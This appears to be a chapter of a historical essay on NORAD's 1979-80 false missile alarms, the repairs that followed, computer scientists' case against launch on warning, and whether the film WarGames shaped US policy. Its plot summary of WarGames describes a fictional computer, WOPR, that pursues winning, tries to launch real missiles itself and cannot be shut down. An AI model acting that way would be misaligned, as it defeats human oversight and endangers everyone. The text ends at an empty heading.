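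Brown had a similar worry. In his June 7 memo to Carter, he admitted that his confidence in the computers had weakened further and said he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from causing a real one "to be ignored." Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, had seen signs of this problem after the November alarm. In a memo that the National Security Archive published, he wrote that such alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by "complacency about handling them."

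A calculation with invented figures shows why the worry was reasonable. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, a real attack would always appear on the screen, and false missiles appear on one day in ten years. When missiles appear, the chance that they are real is about 3.5 percent. If false missiles instead appear on 3 days out of 10, as they did between May 28 and June 6, 1980, that chance falls to about 1 in 30,000. An officer who then dismisses missiles on the screen is reasoning correctly, but will also dismiss a real attack unless other evidence confirms it. The sensors' direct lines could provide that evidence because the faulty chip did not affect them.

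### What NORAD repaired

NORAD installed error checks, a display of outgoing messages, and monitors that set off an alarm whenever an attack message went out. Technicians checked more than 3,000 wires in over 400 circuits and corrected the errors they found. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began studying weaknesses in how people and machines worked together in the missile-warning system.

Under another change, NORAD's commander released all outgoing warning messages, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress. This let a person stop a false message, but it could also delay a true one. SAC faced a similar trade-off under its new rule, which made it wait for NORAD's confidence or direct sensor data before preparing its forces.

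The most expensive repair was a separate test center outside Cheyenne Mountain, which cost $16 million. Engineers could test software there instead of on the live system, so GAO expected no repetition of the November alarm. Before that alarm, a lack of money had blocked a separate test computer. Afterward, officials completed a set of approvals in less than two months, which Hart and Goldwater said would normally have taken 12 to 18 months.

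Outside experts concluded in October 1980 that the main computers could safely return to full operation, and Brown approved the return on November 6. Hart and Goldwater still expected false alerts and wrote that the country would have to rely on the "collective judgment" of the people running the system.

GAO agreed that no system could cover every exception, but considered the November and June alarms preventable. It attributed them to errors in operating procedures and inadequate software checks of outgoing messages. It also wrote that false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis," but did not explain how. This does not quite contradict the senators, who had denied only that the country was close to nuclear war.

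### The computers behind the officers

GAO had been warning about NORAD's computers since 1978. In 1970, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had decided that NORAD should use the military's standard worldwide command system computers, which were poorly suited to processing a continuous stream of live data. NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity, and it tracked most objects in space with less accurate methods than it had planned. By 1981, the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions.

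GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), a summary of its testimony to a House subcommittee, says that nobody had acted effectively on the agency's earlier recommendations. The Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack appeared on its screens.

Senators Hart and Goldwater disagreed with GAO about why NORAD had such poor computers. The senators blamed federal purchasing rules, which applied to missile-warning and payroll computers alike, and wanted NORAD exempted. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the false alarms. Buying the computers had taken 34 months, which was normal. Getting them into full operation was expected to take another 121 months, compared with a typical 30. GAO attributed the delay to the unsuitable computers and to divided management, with four offices overseeing eight contractors.

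GAO's explanation is more convincing because the Air Force's inspector general had reached a similar conclusion about the causes, and the Defense Department also denied that purchasing had caused the June alarms. GAO did have a possible reason to be lenient toward the purchasing rules, since it was reporting to Representative Jack Brooks and the rules came from a 1965 law known as the Brooks Act. Both investigations found that too many organizations shared responsibility. Hart and Goldwater recommended putting one commander in charge of the system's resources.

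The House subcommittee held hearings on May 19 and 20, 1981. Milton Socolar, GAO's acting head, testified that NORAD's situation was "very close to critical," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Home-front shield needs replacing, Congress told*. NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, responded by describing improvements made since the alarms.

The House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981) includes the transcript of the second day of testimony. Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, brought a duplicate of the failed circuit board and blamed a single chip. He testified that the system had worked flawlessly since returning to service, but he agreed with GAO that NORAD had been made to buy the standard computers.

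The full House Committee on Government Operations published its findings in *NORAD Computer Systems Are Dangerously Obsolete* (1982). NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'* reported in March 1982 that the committee welcomed the repairs but warned that similar mishaps could happen again. The committee doubted that the Defense Department could provide "a timely, effective missile warning system," and wanted modern computers and a backup power supply.

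The power supply mattered because officers could not judge data they did not receive. A GAO official told NZPA-Reuter that the computers had often gone down, once for more than 12 hours. Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that even an ordinary power failure usually left the computers without electricity for five or six minutes before the secondary source took over. A missile from a nearby submarine could cover about half its flight in that time. The case for relying on human judgment concerned false alarms, but such judgment offered little protection against missing an attack during a blackout.

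Bowsher reported some progress. The Joint Chiefs had dropped the requirement for standard computers in August 1981, and a backup power supply was almost finished. But NORAD was still using the old computers and did not expect replacements before 1992. False reports had also continued.

In June 1980, officers had treated disagreement between the command posts' screens as one of three signs of a false alarm. But NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts did not process data identically, so they could produce different assessments from the same information. The screens could therefore disagree during a real attack too, which made disagreement weaker evidence of a false alarm. The Air Force had known about the differences since 1980, and about half of them remained in 1985.

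### Should the June alerts have ended sooner?

Podvig agrees that keeping people in the loop is vital, but concludes from the June alarms that doing so "does not really guarantee anything." He argues that officers gave too much weight to a screen of random numbers when the sensors contradicted it. In his view, they followed their checklists over their own judgment. The checklists had no option for an officer who did not trust the display, and the officers apparently did not feel free to invent one. The checklists also reflected the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute.

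His strongest evidence is the Threat Assessment Conference of June 3, which the Pentagon's duty officer called nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. Hart and Goldwater thought the purpose was to end the incident, but the conference still triggered protective measures, including the takeoff of the Pacific Command's aircraft. The procedure continued even though the officers had already judged the data correctly.

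Podvig is less convincing when he says the lower-level Missile Display Conferences should not have happened on June 3 or June 6. These calls were routine, and holding one about unexplained missile counts seems like good judgment.

Podvig also objects that SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the June 6 conference ended. But false counts kept appearing for the first ten of those minutes, and the crews had already been told to shut down their engines, so waiting did little harm. Sending the crews to their aircraft in the first place is harder to defend, because the same fault had caused an alarm three days earlier and NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

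Hart and Goldwater considered SAC's response prudent on both days. Bombers on the ground would have only a few minutes to escape. Starting their engines did not send them to attack, because senior leaders would have had to take many more steps first. Brown added that SAC had once kept armed bombers in the air but now kept them on the ground, so crews had to react to any missile warning, however doubtful.

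Even Podvig allows that preparing the bombers was "arguably" reversible and not escalatory on its own. The senators were right that it did not bring the United States close to launching an attack. But they considered only what the Americans could undo, and Soviet officers might have mistaken the preparations for the start of an attack. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could appear on Soviet warning systems and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official quoted by the National Security Archive would not rule it out and could only hope that the Soviet Union had "the safeguards we do."

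## Why did computer scientists oppose launch on warning?

During the 1980s, a group of American computer scientists argued that nobody could make a warning system reliable enough for launch on warning. Their best argument was that such systems can fail when something happens that their designers didn't foresee, which is a reason to avoid rushed human decisions as well as automatic ones. Officers recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they had a few minutes to compare displays and telephone each other. Under launch on warning, the president would need those same minutes to decide whether to fire.

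### Why expertise seemed to matter

In 1981, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California started an electronic mailing list about the danger of nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how the discussion spread to Stanford and how the group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1982. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, a computerized air defense system. The military funded much of American computer science, and Xerox was one of the places where researchers could work without that funding. The founders modeled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members campaigned against nuclear war as doctors.

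Members of CPSR debated whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on the limits of computers, and most of the group's early publications did so. Computer scientists know how large programs go wrong, but they have no special authority on whether nuclear deterrence is moral. Finn and DuPont write that members gained credibility by criticizing their own field's products, sometimes at the risk of losing jobs or contracts. At its peak in 1988–89, CPSR had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members.

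If the only objection to launch on warning were that computers are unreliable, better computers would answer it. CPSR therefore needed to show that some unreliability would remain however much the engineering improved.

### Borning's argument

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with CPSR, made the fullest case against launch on warning in 1987. He argued that a system whose failure could help start a nuclear war must meet a higher standard than any other computer system, and that there was considerable doubt whether anyone could meet it. He did not claim to prove that the warning system would fail, but his argument left the burden of proof with the people who wanted to rely on it.

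His first premise was that complex systems fail in many ways, and that the remedies cause new failures. Engineers cope with broken parts by adding spares, but the spares make the system more complicated. The first space shuttle had four main flight computers running the same software and a fifth as a backup. Unlike a single computer, they had to be synchronized with each other. A programmer's correction to an earlier timing error left a 1 in 67 chance that they would not be properly synchronized when the crew switched them on, and this delayed the launch.

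Borning also cited an estimate that each repair to a program has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new error. If every new error also needs a repair, removing 100 errors takes an average of 125 to 200 repairs. Programmers still make progress at that rate as long as the program's job stays the same, but new weapons kept changing what the command system had to do.

The second premise concerned the specification, which Borning considered the hardest problem because a designer cannot write instructions for a situation that nobody has imagined. The moon at Thule was one of his examples, but the problem also occurred outside radar. The Gemini V spacecraft landed 100 miles from its target because a programmer had ignored the Earth's motion around the sun. In 1979, operators shut down five nuclear reactors after someone found a mistake in a program for predicting earthquake damage. The program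 added numbers without first removing their minus signs, so 3 and −3 came to 0 instead of 6.

Designers usually find such omissions by using the system. The moon rises regularly, so it exposed the mistake at Thule within days. But a warning system also has to work when both countries have their forces on high alert, and nobody can create a series of nuclear crises to test it. Simulations help less than they seem to, because the people who write them include only the circumstances they have thought of. Even in an ordinary exercise, PRIME TARGET in 1977, only 38 percent of attempts to use the military's worldwide command computers succeeded. The writer Daniel Ford once asked General Paul Wagoner, who ran NORAD's combat operations, to demonstrate a direct telephone line to the Pentagon. Wagoner picked up the phone and heard nothing, because he did not know that he had to dial 0.

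Borning's last premise was that American and Soviet forces formed a single system, because each side watched the other and reacted to its alerts. In calm times, he thought, this system had enough human checks to absorb one error or even a few. In a crisis, officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning as a computer error, and unrelated events could look like parts of one plan.

He took an example from the political scientist Paul Bracken. On the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster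 reportedly feared that the four reports together might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for a massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

Still, Borning wrote that the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because people had time to notice the error and a second kind of sensor would have had to confirm an attack. In a shorter version for general readers, he concluded that an isolated computer or operator error was probably not a significant risk of war compared with other dangers. He was more worried about a computer fault during a crisis, with both sides on alert.

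Borning argued that the false alarms had been harmless because officers had time to check them and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were fairly calm. Launch on warning would take away much of that time. Governments would also probably switch it on only during a crisis, which Borning took as an admission that they did not fully trust the warning system. They would then be relying on that system when they most needed to be careful.

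The amount of time launch on warning would take away depends on the type of missile. Officers needed about three minutes to recognize the alarm of June 3, 1980, as false. That would probably have been soon enough for intercontinental missiles, which by Marsh's estimate leave the president at least 14 minutes, but a missile from a nearby submarine leaves at most three minutes.

Countries that plan to ride out an attack also face the testing problem, because their commanders would have to communicate after nuclear explosions. Borning admitted this and doubted that their communication systems would work either. But a communications failure after an attack may leave a country unable to retaliate, while a warning system failure under launch on warning may lead it to start the war.

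### What a proof of correctness leaves out

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war, explained why launch on warning would not be safe even if its software were proven correct. The Defense Department was spending millions of dollars in the 1980s on program verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of testing to show that a program is correct.

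To prove a program correct, someone first writes a specification in a formal language. The specification sets out the result the program should produce, and the program contains the steps for producing it. The proof establishes that any computer following those steps will meet the specification. Smith used a program for splitting a number into factors:

1. The specification requires two numbers that multiply to give the original number. Given 14, the program answers 1 and 14. It meets the specification, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7.
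2. The programmer adds a rule that neither answer may be 1. The program now answers −1 and −14, which also meets the specification.

Both programs are "correct," but neither does what the programmer wanted. Smith thought computer scientists should call this property "relative consistency" instead of correctness, because the proof shows only that two descriptions written by people are consistent.

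He considered another gap more serious, the one between the world and the model on which both the program and the specification depend. The model is a simplified picture of the world that leaves some things out. The proof does not show whether the model matches the world.

The moon alarm illustrates how a program could be proved correct and still give a false warning. Suppose the specification for a warning radar requires the computer to calculate an object's distance from the time since the last pulse. A mathematician could prove that the program does this for every echo. The proof would remain valid when the moon rose and returned echoes from much earlier pulses, but the computer would place the moon within missile range because the specification is based on a model in which every echo comes from the latest pulse. A simulation built on the same model would not reveal the mistake, because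 it would not include the moon.

Verification was also limited by program size. In 1985, researchers could prove properties of programs a few hundred lines long, but the planned missile-defense system would need about 10 million lines. Better methods could close that gap, but Smith's point about models would hold even if every proof were perfect.

The point applies to other software too, including the software that helps land airliners, so it cannot show by itself that launch on warning is unacceptable. People trust landing software because it has worked for years and because its designers could learn from minor failures. Smith also needed Borning's premise that nobody can gain this kind of experience with a nuclear crisis.

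Borning and Smith both blamed the November 1979 alarm on a wrongly loaded test tape. NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the failure, and citing that would have made a stronger case against launch on warning, because designers can guard against a known mistake much more easily than against a failure nobody can explain.

Smith saw a dilemma in deciding how much to leave to people. It is hard to prove anything about human behavior, so a system without people is easier to verify. But in 1960 people had rejected the computer's false report. Smith credited their common sense, though the missing impact points had also given them a clue to the error.

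Smith thought that asking a person to decide about nuclear war in a few seconds should worry us for much the same reasons as asking a computer, because people use simplified models too. Societies expect a responsible person to notice when instructions no longer fit the situation, and this takes time. By his argument, adding a person to a launch procedure achieves little if that person has only seconds to decide and one screen to look at. Smith therefore suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

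David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, did not share all of CPSR's objections to using computers in nuclear weapons research, but he reached a similar view of missile-defense software. In 1985, he resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, and wrote that the shield could not achieve its goals. The system, which CPSR called "an armed early warning system," would have had to attack missiles within about 90 seconds of launch, leaving almost no time for a human decision. Nobody could have tested it fully without a nuclear war.

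A false alarm in such a system would have been less dangerous than launching missiles at cities, but Borning feared that it could set off other forces. The program's director suggested putting important parts under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning objected, as he had to launch on warning, that a crisis was the worst time for an accidental activation.

### Garwin's design

The physicist Richard Garwin thought engineers could keep the risk very small. Under his plan, the president would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way. If it was, about 50 missiles would take off, possibly unarmed until they received a coded command. He wanted to detect an attack with several infrared satellites, and to enable the system only if American submarines became vulnerable.

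Garwin wanted the system mainly to deter a Soviet attack on American silos. *‘Launch On Warning’* (Schaefer, 1981), a critical article in the magazine Science for the People, reports that he also made a moral case for it. None of the land-based missiles would be aimed at Soviet missiles, so the system would not help the United States to strike first. He admitted that some chance of error would remain but thought it worth accepting.

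To estimate the chance of an accidental launch, he multiplied two numbers:

*A* = *N* × *q*

Here *N* is the number of stray signals a year that a missile might mistake for a launch code, *q* is the chance that any one of them matches the code, and *A* is the expected number of accidental launches a year. If the code has 20 decimal digits, *q* is 1 in 10²⁰. Garwin expected fewer than one stray signal a year from lightning or electrical noise. Even at 1,000 signals a minute, or 526 million a year, a match would occur about once in 190 billion years. By his estimate, the risk at that rate would shorten the average human life by less than 0.1 seconds.

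Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading" because it left out every other cause of a mistaken launch, such as a false warning that the president believes. Let *W* be the yearly chance of a mistaken launch from those other causes. The total risk is then about *A* + *W*. If *W* is 1 in 10,000, it is about 20 million times as large as *A*, so a longer code makes no practical difference to the total.

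Two parts of the design would also have added to *W*. First, it relied on infrared satellites alone, without waiting for radar, so it lacked dual phenomenology. Having several satellites protects against a fault in one, but not against something that misleads every infrared sensor. Second, if the 50 missiles took off by mistake, the Soviet Union might detect them and retaliate without knowing they were unarmed.

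This reply is convincing about the calculation but less so about the whole proposal. Garwin limited the number of missiles and considered leaving them unarmed because he thought a mistaken launch was possible. He also claimed only that his system was no more prone to accidental or unauthorized launch than the existing one, and Borning did not measure the existing risk either.

Other critics objected to the president's role in launch on warning. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that it would leave the choice to a "preprogrammed President." William Perry, who had headed research and engineering at the Pentagon under President Carter, said he could not discuss the idea "without breaking into tears."

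Some opponents of launch on warning supported new weapons. Schaefer noticed that editorials in The Economist and Aviation Week used the danger of an accidental launch to argue for the MX, a new missile that the Air Force planned to move among many shelters. If the Soviet Union could not find the missiles, the United States would not have to fire them in a hurry. Schaefer opposed the MX, but the editorials drew a reasonable conclusion from the same premise, one close to Schelling's case for well-protected forces.

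### Doubts inside the government

Officials had been making similar arguments in secret. The National Security Archive (2019) published a White House briefing paper from early in the Nixon administration that dismissed firing on warning as "dangerous and irresponsible." About half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. The author expected the new infrared satellites to produce perhaps one false alarm a year, which was much better but still a lot for a policy of firing on warning.

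A 1978 Pentagon study found that being able to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence. It also warned that the president and every possible successor would need to know the warning system thoroughly, and that someone would have to take over within minutes if communications with the president failed. The study concluded that a president might be able to decide that fast, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

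The military nevertheless added a launch-under-attack option to the nuclear war plan on October 1, 1979. William Odom, who had been on a conference call about an old rocket body that week, sent Brzezinski a memo asking him to have the option removed. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. The option was aimed partly at Soviet silos that would already be empty, and it could provoke a major Soviet response. If the president then ordered a larger strike, explosions from the first wave could destroy many of the warheads in the second. Brzezinski probably did not pass the memo on.

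The November alarm a few weeks later partly contradicted Odom, because the satellites and radars helped show it was false. But sensors that help officers recognize a false alarm might still be too slow or uncertain to confirm a real attack.

Bruce Blair remembered practicing launch on warning about a hundred times as a missile officer between 1972 and 1974, and he believed it was much more than an option. In testimony that Borning quoted, Blair said that official statements were a poor guide to real plans and that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning." He thought the military had little confidence that it could absorb an attack and then retaliate. He called the warning system fairly tolerant of faults, but not tolerant enough to justify relying on launch on warning.

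General Ellis of SAC testified only that launch on warning was an option, useful because an enemy could not be sure whether the United States would use it. He and Blair could both have been right, since a country can keep its policy open while its crews and procedures prepare mainly for one choice. In one scenario in a 1981 Pentagon report, the command system would have had 3.5 minutes from when the first submarine missile appeared until the command posts were attacked, and the report rated the chance of an assured launch as "extremely low." If Blair was right, the forces were relying on a procedure that might have failed in a surprise attack.

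Blair's testimony also makes Garwin's design look better. The design adds a risk of accidental war compared with riding out an attack, but its 50 missiles, which need a second command to arm them, might be an improvement on a large force already geared to launch on warning if they replaced the existing arrangements.

### Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger with CPSR's support, asking the court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. A district judge dismissed the case in July 1984 as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Johnson appealed.

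Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, explained the case at a hearing a year later, recorded in the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals' *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985). Johnson defined launch on warning as any procedures under which the United States might fire missiles in response to an electronic warning before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. His first constitutional objection was that only Congress may declare war, and a launch in peacetime would start one without it. His second was that the president directs the war, and the procedures handed that decision to a computer. Brisson said that Congress could remove the first objection by approving the policy, but not the second.

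The government's lawyer, John Penrose, did not defend launch on warning. He said the issue was whether judges should decide the matter, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision," the Supreme Court's notorious 1857 ruling on slavery. He argued that presidents may use force for a limited time without a declaration of war, and that a nuclear launch would be limited in time, to which a judge replied that it "would be very limited in time for everyone."

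The judges took the constitutional question seriously. One pointed out to Penrose that a system able to start a war without a human decision might itself need the approval of Congress. Another thought being able to respond quickly would be a powerful deterrent. They also pressed Brisson on whether the system existed. She first said that the government had openly threatened to use it and that its use was "certainly possible." Later she said it did exist and the complaint might need amending.

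In November 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the appeals court had upheld the dismissal for a different reason. The court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts may not give advisory opinions on policies that might never exist.

Johnson could hardly have produced such evidence. The launch-under-attack option had been in the war plan for six years, but the plan was secret. Reagan had also signed a directive, classified until 2018, that told the military not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, while leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what the United States would do. This secrecy was meant to deter the Soviet Union, but it also made the policy very difficult to challenge in an American court. The ruling may still have been right on the full facts, because having an option is not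 the same as adopting it as policy.

In a second suit, Johnson claimed that the secretary of defense was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. According to Borning, Johnson now argued that the president would have no time to decide and that the power would pass unlawfully to subordinates. This claim was stronger than the one about computers, because nothing in the declassified plans let a computer launch, but the Pentagon had worried in 1978 about who would decide if nobody could reach the president. The Ninth Circuit considered launch on warning again in 1988, in an opinion by Judge Beezer. No court ordered the government to give up the option, and Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, still listed it among the three basic contingencies for which American nuclear forces were prepared.

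## Did the film WarGames change policy?

*WarGames*, a Hollywood thriller about a computer that nearly starts a nuclear war, opened in the United States on June 3, 1983. President Reagan watched it the next evening, and a question he asked about it helped bring about a presidential directive on computer security. But the film was mainly a warning against letting a machine launch missiles, and there is no good evidence that it changed how the United States would decide to launch them.

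### The argument in the plot

In the opening scene, two Air Force officers in an underground post receive an order to fire a nuclear missile, unaware that it is a test. The senior officer takes his hand off the key and apologizes, while the junior officer points a gun at him and shouts for him to turn it. In the film's test, 22 percent of crews fail to launch, according to Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007).

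Before introducing its hero, the film then moves to NORAD, where a computer specialist named John McKittrick says the men failed because "they knew what it meant to turn the key." He wants to take people "out of the loop" and give their job to WOPR, a computer that fights World War III as a game around the clock and looks for ways to improve its score. *Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel, 2021) compares the two scenes, both of which follow men through layers of security to a windowless room.

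The case is reasonable, because deterrence depends on an enemy expecting retaliation, and the real military also worried about the people who would carry it out. In *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, Campbell (1985) reported that about 115,000 Americans worked closely with nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s, the Defense Department removed about 5,000 people a year from such duties, for reasons that included drug abuse, negligence and mental or physical illness. Campbell, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, pointed out that computers don't drink, take drugs or get bored, but argued that they bring dangers of their own.

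If 1,000 missiles each had their own crew and 22 percent of the crews refused to launch, the other 780 missiles would still destroy the Soviet Union, so McKittrick's figure doesn't show that deterrence was in trouble. Reluctant crews would also be a poor safeguard against a mistaken order, because the same 780 missiles would launch.

The case against automation in *WarGames* begins when David Lightman, a Seattle high school student looking for unreleased computer games, dials into the military computer WOPR without knowing what it is. He starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and NORAD's officers see the simulated Soviet attack on their screens and prepare to retaliate. David asks WOPR whether this is a game or real, and it replies, "What's the difference?" Unlike the system in *Fail-Safe*, which has a failed component, WOPR is dangerous with every part working, because its designers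 gave it the goal of winning and no way to distinguish a simulation from a war.

Stephen Falken, the scientist who created the program, persuades NORAD's commander, General Beringer, to ride out the supposed attack. When the first warheads should have landed, bases that the screens show as destroyed answer the telephone, which exposes the false alarm. WOPR still tries to win by launching the real missiles itself, and the silos no longer have crews to stop it. The officers can't switch it off because the missiles would launch if it went dead, much as with the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*. David and Falken finally have it play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. This is an odd ending for a film about not trusting machines, since the computer works out for itself that nuclear war is pointless.

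The last part of the plot is the least realistic. In the real system, separate computers handled warning and launch. WOPR also finds a ten-character launch code one character at a time, which takes at most 360 tries with 26 letters and 10 digits. A well-designed lock would reveal only whether the whole code was right, leaving about 3.7 quadrillion possibilities.

### What the writers drew on

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes started in 1979 with a script about a dying scientist, inspired by Stephen Hawking, and a rebellious boy who understands him. They added computers later, according to Wired's oral history *WarGames* (2008). Peter Schwartz, a futurist at the Stanford Research Institute, told them about young hackers and the computerized war games the institute ran for the military. John Draper, famous for getting free telephone calls with a toy whistle, described dialing number after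 number until a computer answered.

The film's writers asked Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist, whether a hacker could reach NORAD this way. Ware had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network. According to Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, he answered that NORAD's computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but some officers left a port open so they could work from home on weekends. Ware's opinion carries some weight because he had helped to design NORAD's software, but he was only explaining how a hacker could get into the computer, which doesn't show that the hacker could fire missiles.

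Lasker and Parkes toured NORAD in 1980, the summer of the faulty-chip alarms. Its commander, James Hartinger, took them for a drink and became the model for Beringer. Lasker has told the story in two ways. In Wired's version, Hartinger agrees that machines are taking over and says he sleeps well knowing that he is in charge. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Hartinger also mentions false alarms and complains that the Defense Department keeps pressing him to save time by removing people. The only evidence for that complaint, which would be remarkable from NORAD's commander, is a screenwriter's memory decades later.

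The Air Force Historical Foundation states that the test-data alarm of November 1979 inspired the film. The resemblance is close, since in both cases a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens. But the foundation wrongly dates the film to 1980, and the writers themselves credit Hawking, the hackers and their advisers. The alarm may have influenced them through Hartinger or the newspapers, but nobody has shown that it gave them the idea.

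The Air Force was much friendlier to these writers than the Pentagon had been to *Fail-Safe*. Duncan Wilmore, an Air Force public information officer, arranged the NORAD tour and later played a major in the film.

### From Camp David to NSDD-145

Lasker's parents were friends of the Reagans, and he arranged the Camp David screening with Nancy Reagan's office. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was there, told MEL Magazine that Mrs. Reagan was the first to ask whether the film's events could really happen.

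According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, Reagan met his national security staff and 16 members of Congress on June 8 to discuss arms talks and a new missile. He put down his notes, described the film's plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him, "the problem is much worse than you think." The Washington Post reporter Lou Cannon also described Reagan retelling the plot and a lawmaker asking him not to give away the ending. The account of the exchange with Vessey rests mainly on Kaplan's research, which drew on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library.

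Vessey's answer came from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he expected those countries to do the same to the United States. His answer was therefore about spies and intruders. Kaplan does not report that anyone looked into the separate question of whether a computer could start a war.

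Reporters were also asking officials about the film. Mandel cites the scholar Stephanie Schulte, who found that every major American news organization asked whether the plot could happen. Histories of the film do not describe any formal reply from NORAD or the Pentagon. A flat denial like the one in 1962 would have been awkward, because Vessey had privately told the president the opposite about computer security.

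Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, or NSDD-145, on September 17, 1984, fifteen months after he questioned Vessey. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft of the directive, is consistent with Kaplan's account but does not prove it. According to its routing note, dated September 7, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question, and the NSA supplied a draft. Adding computers had greatly changed the policy's scope, and the NSA's role was already controversial. The note does not mention the film.

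Some officials had worried about computer security for more than a decade, and they would probably have updated the 1977 policy eventually. The film most likely contributed by interesting the president in the subject, which sped up the work.

The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), warned that electronic systems were "highly susceptible" to interception and unauthorized access. It created a steering group of senior officials and made the NSA's director the national manager for security. Government systems had to meet the new standards, but the government was only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies. Kaplan's claim that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including personal ones, overstates what the text required.

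The directive did take effect. In October 1986, the Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which extended protection to government information that was not secret. But Representative Jack Brooks, for whom GAO had earlier investigated NORAD's computers, did not want an intelligence agency to have such a role at home, and he sponsored a law that overrode the directive. GAO testified to a House committee in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that the bill and the directive had much of the same purpose, so the dispute was more about who should be in charge of protecting computers than about whether to protect them.

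### Clips in the hearing room

Congress also took up computer crime. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering anti-hacking bills in 1984 watched clips from *WarGames*, and that participants called it a realistic picture of the threat. The resulting provisions, part of a larger crime bill, were the first federal laws against hacking. They led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal anti-hacking law.

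Lawmakers also had a real case to consider. In the summer of 1983, Milwaukee high school students who called themselves the 414s, after their area code, got into unclassified military networks. Gizmodo reports that the film had inspired them, so it may have contributed to the problem that lawmakers were using it to illustrate. Congress might have acted on the intrusions anyway, so it is hard to say how much the film alone influenced the law.

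### Launch procedures

David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for David Lightman, makes the strongest claim for the film's effect on nuclear safety. He told MEL Magazine that, after Reagan saw the film, both superpowers took more of their systems offline and "more humans were put in the loop." He offered no document or example to support this. The released text of NSDD-145 deals with protecting information from spies and other intruders, and contains nothing about who may order a launch or how officers should check a warning. At least one paragraph remains secret.

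The United States also had no computer like the film's WOPR to disconnect, because its missile launches already required people. NORAD had begun moving its software tests to a separate center after the alarm of November 1979, well before the film. The policy closest to the film's subject seems not to have changed, since American forces kept the option of launching under attack.

Reagan had heard about the warning system's weaknesses before he saw *WarGames*. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* says he received what amounted to an accelerated course in command and control in November 1981, including a flight on the airborne command post. CIA's *The Brink*, a study of the 1983 war scare, reports that he was stunned to learn, apparently by mid-1982, how fragile the warning and response system was.

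Weinberg denied that films had changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. As a former press aide, he would naturally resist the idea that the president got his policies from the movies, but the earlier briefings support his account. He also acknowledged that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's wish to rid the world of the nuclear threat.

### What audiences took from it

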